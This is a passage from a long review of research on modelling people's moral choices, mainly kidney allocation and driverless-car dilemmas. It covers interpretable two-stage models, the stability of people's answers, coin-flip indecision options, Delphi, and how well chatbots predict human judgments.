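Thirteen participants thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, and 17 wanted caution and substantial human oversight. One hoped that following a computer's answer would spare people guilt, while others feared decisions made without empathy. Another objected that AI systems "don't have my thought process" and might therefore rank priorities differently, an objection that would still apply to a system whose predictions were accurate.

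### Editing features before comparing patients

Several of the same researchers then designed a model that could represent some of these shortcuts. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, divide a decision into two stages. In the first, an editing rule turns each fact about a patient into a score. The program learns a separate rule for each feature, which might rise steadily, level off, jump at a threshold or stay flat. In the second stage, a fixed rule adds up each patient's scores and compares the totals:

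$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i h_i(a_i) - \sum_i h_i(b_i)\Big)$$

Here *a* and *b* are the two patients' values for feature *i*, *h* is the editing rule for that feature, and σ converts the difference between the totals into a probability. If σ is the logistic function, this is a Bradley-Terry model whose scores come from the editing rules. Ordinary logistic regression is the special case in which every editing rule is a straight line.

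Cousins and colleagues derive this form from a few axioms about choice. The order of the patients must not affect who gets chosen. The probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C must determine the probability of choosing A over C. The effect of changing two features of a patient must follow from the effects of changing each one alone. They also assume, as a technical condition, that for any patient and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, some other patient would be chosen over the first with that probability. A looser version of the axiom about changing two features allows the value of one feature to alter the editing rules for others, so that extra years of life might count only for patients without dependents.

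A threshold rule and a linear model can disagree. Suppose a person gives a patient 6 points for having any dependents, however many, and 1 point for each year of life gained. Patients with zero, one and two dependents get 0, 6 and 6 points for having dependents. A linear model has to give each dependent the same weight, and the straight line closest to those scores rises by 3 points per dependent.

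| Difference between the patients | Points in the person's rule | Points in the linear model |
|---|---|---|
| One dependent against none | 6 | 3 |
| Two dependents against none | 6 | 6 |
| Two dependents against one | 0 | 3 |

Suppose patient A has one dependent and would gain 12 years, while patient B has two dependents and would gain 10. The person's rule gives A 18 points and B 16, so A gets the kidney. The linear model gives A 15 points and B 16, so it predicts that the person will choose B.

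If A would gain 15 years instead, both methods choose A, by 21 to 16 and 18 to 16, and the model's prediction counts as correct in an accuracy test. But the linear model still counts B's second dependent in B's favour. A doctor relying on it would tell B that his second child had been considered and outweighed, although the person whose judgment the model was supposed to represent gave that child no weight.

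Cousins and colleagues tested their model on kidney choices from earlier research on how people's answers change over time. Five of the six had co-written that research. Fifteen people took part in one study and 40 in another, answering questions on ten days. Excluding repeated questions, people gave an average of about 383 answers each in the first study and 330 in the second. The program fitted a model to 70% of each person's answers and predicted the rest, repeating this with 20 random splits. The team also simulated five people who followed known shortcuts. The table shows the average percentage of correct predictions.

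| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90 | 90 | 89 |
| Logistic regression | 90 | 89 | 85 |
| Neural network | 89 | 86 | 87 |
| Additive model with flexible curves | 87 | 84 | 88 |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 86 | 85 | 87 |
| Single decision tree | 83 | 79 | 82 |

The two-stage model and logistic regression perform almost equally well on real people. The two-stage model does clearly better only on the simulated people, who were designed to use shortcuts. Real participants may use thresholds less than the interviews suggest, or the questions may have been poor at revealing them. For instance, the number of dependents was always zero, one or two, and with so few values a threshold is hard to tell apart from a linear effect.

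The simulations show that the model can recover a person's steps when it can represent them. One simulated person gave a point to the patient who would gain more years, a point to any patient with dependents and a point to anyone who had waited more than six years, with some random noise. The fitted editing rules jumped in the right places for dependents and waiting time. For one real participant, the rules suggested that a first dependent mattered much more than a second, that extra decades of life counted only for patients without dependents, and that past crimes hardly mattered. The model predicted 78% of this participant's answers, compared with 76% for logistic regression. These rules are a plausible account of how the participant decided, but Cousins and colleagues did not check whether the participant would recognise it, and they say such models still need testing with users.

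The fitted model also can't represent some of the shortcuts from the interviews, because it scores each patient before comparing them. Suppose someone ignores any two-year difference in waiting time. The model must then give the same score to waits of zero and two years, two and four, and four and six, so it also ignores a six-year difference. Counting how many features favour each patient causes a similar problem. A patient with two dependents gets one point against a patient with one, who gets one point against a patient with none. But two dependents against none is also worth only one point, and no fixed set of scores can produce all three results. This may explain why the two-stage model beat both logistic regression and the neural network on every simulated person except the one who counted features.

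Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes violate the axioms, and ask whether a model that rules out such violations matches how people decide or an idealised version of it. The violations matter for predicting what a person will say. If the goal is instead to estimate what the person would say if they were thinking more clearly, it may be right to exclude some violations, though the answers alone can't show which.

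In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) argue that even a perfect model of someone's choices between two patients could miss part of what that person wants. For example, the person might want the policy as a whole to avoid harming one group disproportionately. Who should get one kidney then depends on who gets the others, and a question about two patients doesn't include that information. Flanigan and Si prove that some priorities of this kind cannot be detected from the answers to such questions, however many are asked.

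### Finding what a simple model missed

Research on driverless cars offers another way to look for missing steps, using far more data. In the Moral Machine experiment, visitors to a website decided whom a car should kill when it could not avoid a crash. People in more than 200 countries and territories made about 40 million decisions. The characters included children, doctors, criminals, dogs and cats, and some were crossing the road legally and others illegally.

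*Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) used about 15 million of the decisions, all between two groups of pedestrians. Its simple model used 22 weights to give each type of character a value and to penalize swerving and crossing illegally. This model predicted 75.6% of choices. A neural network with more than 3,000 adjustable numbers did worse on small samples but reached 76.8% on the full data, which suggested that people's choices followed a pattern the simple model left out.

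To improve the simple model, Agrawal and colleagues looked at where it disagreed with the network, rather than at its biggest errors on the raw data. In the case with the biggest error, 99% of 649 people had apparently chosen to kill four humans and save a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, only 11% to 26% chose to kill the humans. The 99% result was probably noise, and changing the model to explain it would have made the model worse.

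The simple model's disagreements with the network were more useful. When a human was crossing illegally in front of the car and an animal was crossing legally on the other side, the simple model added its two penalties together and often predicted that most people would sacrifice the human, but most people saved the human. Agrawal and colleagues therefore added one rule favouring humans over animals and another favouring the young over the old. They kept adding combinations of features in this way until the readable model matched the network's 76.8%.

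The method also found exceptions to the new rules. In a follow-up experiment, participants chose to save a criminal from the car at the expense of a dog 11% to 28% less often than they chose to save other people at the expense of a dog. Such experiments are better evidence of a real pattern than a good fit is, because the researchers specified the pattern before collecting the new answers. But the model combines everyone's decisions, so its rules describe the group and may not match the steps any one person takes to decide. People also disagree, which limits how accurate any such model can be. Even predicting the majority's answer to every dilemma would be right only 80.4% of the time.

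Later researchers have continued to use simple weights for these data. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) represents the views of 137 countries with 24 weights each. To be included, a country needed at least 1,000 complete scenarios and a model that reproduced at least half of the answers used to fit it. Random guessing would also get half right on average, so meeting this accuracy threshold is weak evidence that the weights describe a country's views.

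Others have tried to make neural networks easier to inspect. In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) trained a small transformer, the kind of network used in language models, on Moral Machine decisions. It has two layers and about 104,000 adjustable numbers, and it correctly predicts 77% of choices in new dilemmas, compared with 77.5% for a larger version. Using 20,000 invented scenarios, they estimated that adding a pregnant woman to a group raises the network's preference for saving that group by 12 percentage points, while adding a criminal lowers it by 10. They traced the treatment of criminals mainly to the first layer and the preference for humans over animals mainly to the second.

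These findings are about the network's steps, and there is no evidence that people also consider criminal status first and species second. The account of the network is also incomplete. Goel and colleagues identified 45 neurons that seemed to help compute its moral scores, but disabling them only reduced the network's agreement with those scores from 92.1% to 90.8%.

In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) use short written scenarios, 300 in all, instead of fixed lists of characters. They asked 101 people to blame, support or stay neutral about actions such as stealing, lying and euthanasia. Their program groups scenarios about the same kind of action that drew similar mixtures of answers. A language model then describes each group with yes-or-no features, and the program learns how strongly each feature indicates a group. The program can therefore treat the same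 act as acceptable in one context and wrong in another, much as some interview participants gave dependents different importance for different patients.

The method matched the majority verdict in about 60% of scenarios, compared with about 30% when the researchers asked language models for a verdict directly. Random guessing among three answers would get about 33%, and the language models were fairly small, so they are a weak baseline. A readable feature can also be wrong. In one published example, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards his barn late at night. The recorded features include "armed attacker", although the description doesn't say the stranger was armed.

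### What readability costs

In the kidney data, the two readable models, the two-stage model and logistic regression, were at least as accurate as the neural network and the random forest. In the Moral Machine data, the readable model was at first 1.2 percentage points less accurate than the less readable one, but Agrawal and colleagues eliminated that gap by adding rules.

Rudin argues that this is normal for data in tables when the outcomes are noisy, meaning that identical cases can have different outcomes. Much of what a complex model could learn beyond a simple one is then noise, which doesn't help it predict new cases. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) adds that noise leads analysts to choose simpler kinds of model, and that a larger share of the models of that kind then perform nearly as well as the best one. Moral survey answers are noisy in this way, since people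 sometimes answer the same question differently.

According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends mostly on complicated combinations of features, though they remain competitive on small tables of data. The kidney surveys described patients with only four or five features. A hospital's full records, or cases written in ordinary language, might contain combinations that an additive model would miss.

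Accuracy also depends on the form of the readable model. A single decision tree is easy to follow, but it was 7 points less accurate than the two-stage model in the first kidney study and 11 points less in the second. The additive model with flexible curves was 3 and 6 points less accurate, even though it also adds up a score for each feature. The two-stage model allows only curves that never change direction, which probably stops it from fitting noise. Simpler curves are also easier to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, points out that additive models considered readable often contain curves too irregular to interpret. On six standard datasets, a version restricted to simple shapes was about as accurate as standard additive models.

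For short lists of patient features, accuracy is not a good reason to prefer a model nobody can read. Accuracy also doesn't show which readable model matches how people decide, because logistic regression and the two-stage model predict real people's choices about equally well but describe different ways of deciding. To choose between them, researchers could ask more questions on which the two models disagree, such as a choice between a patient with one dependent and a patient with two, and then ask participants whether they really use the rule the model found.

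## Answers that change and cases people cannot decide

The two-stage model and logistic regression both correctly predicted about 90% of people's choices about which patient should get a kidney. How good 90% is depends on how often those people would have given the same answers again. If someone chooses patient A on Monday and patient B on Thursday without learning anything new, a model that fits Monday's answer will get Thursday's wrong, and a more sophisticated model might do no better.

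Researchers ran the two studies behind those choices to find out how often people change their answers. They repeated some pairs of patients in every session over two weeks. When one patient was clearly the stronger candidate, people almost always repeated their answer. On controversial pairs, they changed their answers 10% to 18% of the time. Changes were more common when people found a pair difficult or took longer to answer.

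### Measuring stability

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with more people. They analysed 404 participants who gave valid answers in at least three of five sessions, held about two days apart. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, described by eight features. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the features and patients reordered to make the repeats harder to recognise.

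In one repeated pair, patient A did not drink and had no criminal record, but was obese and had no dependents. Patient B had three dependents and was of normal weight, but drank one drink a day and had two convictions for serious crimes. The patients were otherwise the same.

Response stability is how often a person gives their usual answer to a repeated pair:

$$RS = \frac{\text{times the person gave their usual answer}}{\text{times the person saw the pair}}$$

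Someone who sees the pair ten times and chooses A eight times has a response stability of 0.8. The lowest possible value is 0.5, because a person's usual answer is the one they give at least half the time.

A person's answers to a few hard pairs can waver while their priorities stay the same. To look for changes in priorities, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate logistic model to each session's answers and had the models predict 10,000 random pairs. Model stability is how often two sessions' models agree, corrected for chance:

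$$MS = \frac{p_{obs} - p_{exp}}{1 - p_{exp}}$$

Here *p*<sub>obs</sub> is the share of pairs on which the models agree, and *p*<sub>exp</sub> is the share on which they would agree by chance. If two models agree on 85% of pairs and each chooses the left-hand patient half the time, *p*<sub>obs</sub> is 0.85 and *p*<sub>exp</sub> is 0.50, so model stability is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.7.

On average, participants changed their answers to a repeated pair between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They did so least often on the two pairs in which seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. People who gave weight to many features changed their answers more often than people who relied on a few.

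The models also agreed less when the sessions were further apart, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Some disagreement would occur even if nobody's priorities changed, because with only 60 answers to estimate eight weights, a few stray answers can shift the estimates. But this error should be about as large for sessions two days apart as for sessions a week apart, so the decline in agreement over time is better evidence of real change than the disagreement itself.

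### The limit on accuracy

Suppose someone chooses patient A 80% of the time whenever they see a certain pair. A model that sees only the patients' features can do no better than to predict A every time, and it will be right 80% of the time. Over a whole test, the best possible accuracy is the average of the person's stability on each pair:

$$\text{best accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} s_k$$

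Here *s*<sub>k</sub> is how often the person would give their usual answer to pair *k*. For example, a test might have 70 easy pairs, on which the person gives their usual answer 98% of the time, and 30 hard pairs, on which they give it 80% of the time. A perfect model would on average get 68.6 of the easy pairs and 24 of the hard ones right, or 92.6% overall. If a real model scores 90%, a better model could avoid only 2.6 of its ten errors.

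The same model would score much lower on hard pairs alone, where even a perfect model would score 80%. That is the eight correct predictions out of ten in Sinnott-Armstrong's example. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless we also know how often the person gives the same answer when a question of the same kind is repeated. Researchers have measured this on only a few repeated pairs, so nobody can say exactly how close the 90% in the kidney studies is to the highest possible accuracy.

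A model can still predict a person's answer better than the person's own last answer does. If someone gives their usual answer to a pair 80% of the time, two of their answers match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), when both are usual or both are unusual. A model that has learned the usual answer from many other answers can predict it every time and be right 80% of the time.

Measured stability also tends to be too high. Someone who answered at random would have an expected response stability of about 0.66 after seeing a pair six times, not 0.5, because one answer usually comes up more often by luck. Limits calculated from a few repetitions are therefore too high as well.

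As expected, Keswani and colleagues found that models were less accurate for less stable participants. They split participants at the median of each measure, which left 147 people stable on both and 153 unstable on both. Neural networks trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. The gap was 5 points for a version of GPT-2, an early language model, trained on everyone's answers together, but this model was less accurate for every group. In three of four tests, errors for the unstable group also became more common as time passed after training.

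Some of the gap is unavoidable, since people who contradict themselves are harder to predict. But the model represents people who struggle with these decisions much less well than others, and hospital staff who read that it is "90% accurate" on average might assume that it represents everyone about equally well.

Telling the model how stable a person's answers are doesn't improve its predictions much. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* added a stability score to models of group preferences. Accuracy rose in four of six comparisons, but never by more than about 0.2 percentage points, and in one it fell by 0.7 points. This is not surprising, because knowing that someone often changes their mind doesn't show which patient they will choose next.

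### Why answers change

The cause of a change determines what a model should learn from it.

| Cause | What the answers might look like | What to do in training |
|---|---|---|
| Slips or wavering around a settled view | They go back and forth, but the weights stay similar | Use all the answers and treat the odd ones as noise |
| Fatigue | The person uses fewer features in later sessions | Rely on the earlier answers |
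| Deliberate simplification | The person uses fewer features in later sessions | Rely on the later answers |
| Learning what one thinks | They are erratic at first, then settle | Keep asking, and use the settled answers |
| A real change of view | They switch once and stay switched | Use the answers after the switch |

Fatigue and simplification look the same in the data but call for opposite treatments. Keswani and colleagues found that their steadier participants relied more and more on their most important feature as the sessions went on. These participants may have got tired of reading eight facts about each patient, or they may have worked out, after a hundred or so decisions, that only two or three of the facts mattered to them.

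The less stable participants are just as hard to interpret. Some kept similar weights from session to session but changed their answers to the repeated pairs, which suggests wavering. Others changed their weights a lot and answered faster than the first group. They may have been careless or may not yet have had a settled view.

Some people may have no view on a question. In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of survey research to discuss this possibility in the ratings that companies use to train language models. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same policy question, asked at different times, had almost no correlation. He called these answers non-attitudes, which people give to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend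 excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, because averaging them can't recover a view that people don't hold.

They distinguish non-attitudes from views that people construct on the spot, which depend on whatever the question brings to mind. Repeating a question helps to detect non-attitudes, and rewording it helps to detect constructed views. Neither test catches a consistent misunderstanding. For example, a participant can give stable answers while thinking that "dependents" includes elderly parents, when the survey means only children.

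*How stable are moral judgments* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) describes a study in which people judged the same dilemmas, about sacrificing one person to save others, on three occasions. People who changed an answer the second time mostly did not keep the new one the third time, as they should have if they had thought again and reached a new view. People who scored higher on tests of reflective or open-minded thinking were no more or less likely to change their answers. These dilemmas differ from kidney allocation, but the result suggests treating a changed answer as noise unless there is evidence of a reason for it.

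### Which answer the model should follow

Sometimes there is such evidence, as with the participant in the kidney interviews who came to see working hours as a sign of quality of life. Keswani and colleagues ask whether a model should then follow the earlier view, the later one, some combination, or neither.

Averaging a person's answers cancels out random errors in opposite directions, but it works badly when the person has changed their mind. Suppose a surgeon used to count heavy drinking strongly against a patient, and stopped after learning more about addiction. A model trained equally on his old and new answers would give drinking about half its former weight, which matches neither his old view nor his current one. If he consulted the model, it might flag a decision as out of character when the decision reflected his new view.

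Giving recent answers more weight would solve this problem, but it would also favour answers he gave when he was tired of the questions. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone do not contain enough information to decide, and that researchers need to ask people for their reasons. A simple way to do this would be to show the surgeon two of his conflicting answers and ask which one he stands by, and why. He might also say that the case is too close to decide, an answer most kidney surveys do not allow.

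### Letting people flip a coin

In the first study in *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020), 60 people had to choose one patient from each of 15 pairs, while another 62 could instead "flip a coin to decide who receives the kidney". The second group chose the coin in 275 of 930 decisions, or about 30%.

Undecided people leaned towards the more popular patient, but less strongly than people who were willing to choose. This doesn't fit researchers' common assumption that undecided people regard the options as equal and would split their votes evenly if forced to choose. The more popular patient got 83% of the votes in the group that had to choose. In the second group, that patient would get 77% if the coin flips were split evenly and 89% if they were ignored. If the groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the coin flips would have become votes for the more popular patient.

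For one pair of patients, a forced choice hid many people's preference for leaving the decision to chance. When people had to choose, 54 picked one patient and 6 picked the other. When they could flip a coin instead, more than half (35) did so, while 22 picked the more popular patient and 5 picked the other. Nearly all of those who flipped the coin would probably have picked the more popular patient if forced.

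McElfresh and colleagues describe a similar pattern for two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. Forced to choose, participants overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker, but most would rather flip a coin. They seem to have used the extra drink because they had to choose and the patients differed in no other way, not because they thought it should decide who gets a kidney. A model fitted to the forced choices would still learn a weight for drinking. If an exchange then used the model's scores to break ties, as Freedman and colleagues' algorithm does, the heavier drinker would lose every such tie, although most participants would have given both patients an equal chance.

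However, forcing a choice did not reverse any of the results. In all 15 pairs, both groups chose the same patient more often. The forced-choice survey got the direction of people's preferences right, but it did not measure how many people thought the difference between the patients was too small to settle who gets the kidney, or found the decision too hard.

### Reasons for not choosing

McElfresh and colleagues also tried to find out why people flip. They considered five explanations: the patients are too similar, they are too different, both deserve the kidney, neither does, or neither patient is better in every respect. Each explanation became a model with a threshold, λ. In the model based on similarity, if *d* is the difference between the patients' scores, the chance of a coin flip is:

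$$P(\text{flip}) = \frac{e^{\lambda}}{e^{\lambda} + e^{d} + e^{-d}}$$

With λ = 1, a person flips a coin 57% of the time when the scores differ by 0.2 and 27% of the time when they differ by 2.

In a second study, 132 people judged 40 random pairs each with the coin available, and 26 never used it. For the other 106, the researchers fitted each model to half of the person's answers and tested it on the rest. The similarity model was best for 29 people, and the model in which both patients deserve the kidney for 22. A neural network was best for 30, but it gives no explanation. Surprisingly, the model in which neither patient is better in every respect was not the best for anyone, though conflict between features seems an obvious reason to hesitate.

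These results are tentative because each model learned from only 20 answers, and the differences were small. For a typical participant, the similarity model gave the actual answer a probability of about 43%, compared with 41% for a standard model and 33% for guessing. The results still suggest that people flip coins for different reasons, so a single rule for interpreting coin flips will misread some flips.

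Indecision is also hard to predict. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, trained models on the data from this second study. A neural network predicted 77% of answers when people had to choose but 67% when they could flip a coin, and a decision tree fell from 78% to 64%. Some of the drop comes from having three possible answers instead of two. Leaving out the coin makes a model look more accurate, but only by removing an answer that many people want to give. (Language models, by contrast, rarely choose the coin.)

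Someone may choose the coin out of conviction rather than indecision, because they are sure that a hospital should not compare patients' drinking or dependents and the coin is the only answer that avoids doing so. Research on driverless cars supports this reading. Bigman and Gray, in *Life and death decisions*, reproduced the main Moral Machine results when people had to say whom a car should save, but most people chose to treat both groups equally when given that option. However, a different phrasing in a second study reduced support for equal treatment by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

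Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that people want impartiality in these cases, meaning that personal characteristics should not affect who lives. Because more than one rule can be impartial, they offered people three: choosing at random, alternating between the options, and having the car stay on course. Staying on course was the most popular, ahead of random choice. A kidney survey whose only impartial option is a coin flip may likewise miss people who want another impartial rule, such as first come, first served.

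## Language models as predictors of moral judgment

The kidney models described so far represent each patient as a short list of values, such as age, drinks per day and number of dependents. If a patient is the only person who can interpret for a deaf brother, the model can't use that fact because none of the values records it. A language model reads the case as ordinary text, so nobody has to decide in advance which facts matter. But nobody can say which categories it used, because its billions of adjustable numbers aren't labeled with categories such as age. Its answer may also depend on which patient the text describes first.

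This is close to the purely bottom-up network that Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg outlined in 2021 but set aside in favour of listed features. Another group released such a network the same year.

### Delphi

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues introduced Delphi in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) and published a fuller account, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, in 2025. Given a short description of an act, Delphi classifies the act as good, bad or a matter of personal discretion, and adds a phrase such as "it's rude".

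The team trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million examples. About 87% of them come from an earlier dataset, Social Chemistry, for which crowdworkers read everyday situations from two Reddit forums, an advice column and a set of short stories, and wrote rules of thumb about them, such as that it is rude to run a blender at 5 a.m. The team turned only 292,000 of these rules into some 1.45 million examples by rephrasing acts as questions, adding background and reversing the verdicts to make false statements. Most of the workers whose backgrounds are known were white, educated and American.

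Delphi started from a model with 11 billion parameters that had already been trained on general text and common-sense questions. This earlier training helped Delphi learn from few examples of moral judgments. It reached 86.9% accuracy when trained on about 1,400 examples, or 0.1% of the full set, compared with 93.2% when trained on all of them.

In the main test, crowdworkers judged whether Delphi's answers to 1,000 unseen examples were plausible. By majority vote, they rated 92.8% plausible. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 60.2%, or 82.8% after seeing examples, and the later GPT-4 scored 79.5% without examples. Delphi's score is not comparable with the 90% in the kidney studies, where a prediction counted as correct only if it matched the choice a particular person had made. A rater can find an answer plausible without agreeing with it, and one of the sources of the examples excluded divisive cases.

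Delphi's judgments changed with context. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations to test this. When they added a detail to a simple case, Delphi's judgment always moved in the same direction as people's, and the size of the change also matched in 74.5% of cases.

Delphi failed in several ways. The team combined 38 human rights with 213 social groups and checked whether Delphi affirmed every right for every group. It failed to do so in 1.3% of cases overall, but in about 6% for groups defined by wealth or class, such as poor or homeless people. Changing "have the right" to "should have the right" reduced the overall figure to 0.2%, so Delphi may have treated some of the original sentences as descriptions of how the world is. It also called eating with the left hand in India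 normal, although many people there find it offensive. It made mistakes that people rarely make, on questions such as whether genocide is acceptable if it creates jobs.

Jiang and colleagues tried two fixes for Delphi. One was to retrain it on corrected answers to questions from its public website, which cut the human rights failures from 1.3% to 0.7%. The other splits an act into parts, collects Delphi's verdict on each, adds verdicts from ten written principles such as "do not kill", and searches for the overall verdict that leaves the fewest contradictions. This improved accuracy on extreme questions by 3.7% but lowered it on ordinary ones by 2.0%. Readers can see which part or principle produced the result, but the method doesn't explain Delphi's verdict on each part.

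### When an average becomes a verdict

*A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) objects to Delphi's whole design. Delphi outputs "it's wrong", which tells the user how to act, whereas a survey can report that most respondents disapprove of something without taking a side. Giving a single verdict also hides the disagreement among respondents that a survey would normally show. The paper also argues that an average can't replace ethical debate, because people revise their norms by arguing and by dissenting from the majority view. A model trained on today's answers has no part in that process, and nobody can hold it responsible for its verdicts.

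They add that much of the data is not about morality. For example, Delphi labels drinking soy milk "bad" for someone with a soy allergy, which is health advice.

Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi only describes what people think. They cite the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that a theorist could collect many people's judgments and look for the patterns they share. Rawls later added principles of justice to correct prejudices that a whole population might hold. Some philosophers think shared patterns in people's judgments can support conclusions about what people ought to do, but Jiang and colleagues say this would take further argument, which they do not offer. In their 2025 article, they say Delphi is not ready to be an authoritative guide to everyday decisions. On the soy milk point, they cite psychologists who doubt that a clear line separates moral norms from social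 conventions.

This reply explains what the team intended, but users see only a verdict such as "It's wrong", without whose opinion it is or how many people share it. A kidney model that outputs "patient A" has the same problem. Reporting which population was surveyed and how its answers split, along with the answer, would fix both.

Choosing another dataset may not bring in a different population. In 2026, Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues reviewed 45 datasets in *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models* and traced most of them to three, all built mainly from Reddit and crowdwork and all used to train Delphi. For three of the 45, the reviewers could not tell whether the answers were meant to describe people's opinions or to be correct.

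### Chatbots and the kidney cases

The general chatbots that most people now use were not trained specifically to predict answers to moral surveys. Dickerson and colleagues gave nine of them the kidney allocation choices that people with no specified medical training had faced in earlier studies. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3 and R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024 or 2025.

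The first test used 14 pairs of patients who differed in age, drinking or number of dependents. Each model judged the whole set 60 times. In nine pairs, the patients differed in only one feature. On these, the models mostly agreed with the human majority about age and drinking, favouring younger patients and lighter drinkers. They were less reliable about dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually favoured the patient with fewer dependents, against the human majority. It also changed its preferred patient in five of the 14 pairs when the researchers described patient B first, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro never did.

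The models differed more from people in how they combined features. On the 28 pairs from Freedman and colleagues' survey, every model's top two and bottom two kinds of patient were the same as people's. For the kinds in between, people gave age more weight than drinking, while many of the models did the reverse. Some models chose by a single feature. Both DeepSeek models consistently chose the younger patient, and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. GPT-4o's priorities also changed, with drinking first when its earlier answers stayed in the conversation and age first when they did not.

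Dickerson and colleagues then used pairs of patients that had divided people in earlier research. The models still agreed with people when one patient was clearly the stronger candidate, but on the divisive pairs, most models often chose the less popular patient. They gave more weight than people did to the years of life a patient would gain, and less to time on the waiting list.

In the 14-pair test, 17.3% of people's answers went to the less popular patient, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% of the models' answers. Judging by the case-by-case results, a model's less popular patient is the one that model chose less often, who may not be the one people chose less often. The test therefore compares a crowd of different people with one system answering repeatedly, and a single person who answered 60 times would probably also vary less than a crowd. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital would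 consult one system repeatedly, so its answers should reflect the population's disagreement. That is a good reason not to treat the system's answer as the public's view. But it doesn't show that the model has no information about how people disagree, because the researchers asked each model to choose a patient and never asked what share of people would choose each one.

### What fine-tuning repaired

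Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of the task. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four smaller open models on 3,960 answers, 30 from each of 132 people, and tested them on ten more answers from each person. They compared the results with those of the neural network and decision tree mentioned earlier, which learned only from the kidney answers. The table shows the percentage of answers each model predicted correctly.

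| Model | Two options: before | Two options: after | With a coin flip: before | With a coin flip: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54 | 69 | 41 | 57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57 | 74 | 46 | 59 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 58 | 77 | 45 | 66 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56 | 72 | 41 | 56 |
| Small neural network | – | 77 | – | 67 |
| Decision tree | – | 78 | – | 64 |

Before fine-tuning, the language models predicted choices between two options only slightly better than chance. Afterwards, they favoured lighter drinkers and patients with more dependents about as often as people did. But the best model, with 14 billion parameters, only matched a decision tree. The patients differed in only three variables, each already a column in the data, so the ability to read text did not help.

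After fine-tuning, the models also began to choose the coin, which none of them had done before, but they often chose it in the wrong cases. In more than 60% of their coin choices, the person had picked a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person chose the coin. Some of these errors were unavoidable because the models were given information about the two patients but not about the person answering. If 30% of people choose the coin for each pair, and a model chooses it at random equally often, about 70% of the model's coin choices will be wrong. Giving a larger model a few of one person's answers did not recover that person's preferences either.

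### Newer models and blame

Later models are not always closer to people's answers. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 models in 19 configurations, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Llama 4 Scout. The newest of these models are from spring 2026, and companies have since released stronger ones. In each test case, two patients need the same kidney, and one has a history of heavy drinking, smoking or drug use.

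The models and people agreed almost exactly on whether that patient was responsible for the behaviour, with average ratings of 4.43 and 4.42 out of 5, but they disagreed about who should get the kidney. Of the human participants, 67.6% gave it to the other patient and about 29% chose random allocation. Models that reason at length before answering gave it to the other patient 9.4% of the time, and the other models did so 24.7% of the time. Most configurations chose random allocation in nearly every answer. The models also rated allocation based on past behaviour as more unfair than people did, at 5.6 out of 7 compared with 3.9.

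This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that language models hardly ever flip a coin. To check whether the wording was responsible, Hosseini and colleagues renamed the random option "flip a coin", and the models still chose it. They think the difference comes from the cases. Here the patients differ only in the blameworthy behaviour, which is described as having no medical effect. In the earlier pairs, age or drinking could also suggest how much a patient would benefit.

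Whether the patient could have known the risks hardly affected people's answers. The models, however, assigned much less responsibility when the patient could not have known them. Models that answer without extended reasoning penalised the patient in 12.6% of those cases, compared with 37.4% when the patient could have known.

None of this shows that the models were morally wrong. The British Medical Association's guidance on ventilators doesn't penalise needless risk-taking either, so on this point the models' choices are closer to a professional body's position than to the public's. But a committee that used those choices to forecast public opinion would predict the opposite of the majority view.

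### Asking what people think

A model's own choice can differ a lot from its forecast of what other people will do. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tests six models on cases in which someone witnesses a crime committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The models were asked whether reporting the crime is right, whether people do report it, and whether they would report it themselves. They nearly always called reporting right but predicted that people would report much less often, especially when the offender was close to them. The models' own decisions followed their view of what is right. The researchers compared the forecasts with people's answers in only 80 cases with four annotators, so the study gives little evidence of how accurate the forecasts are.

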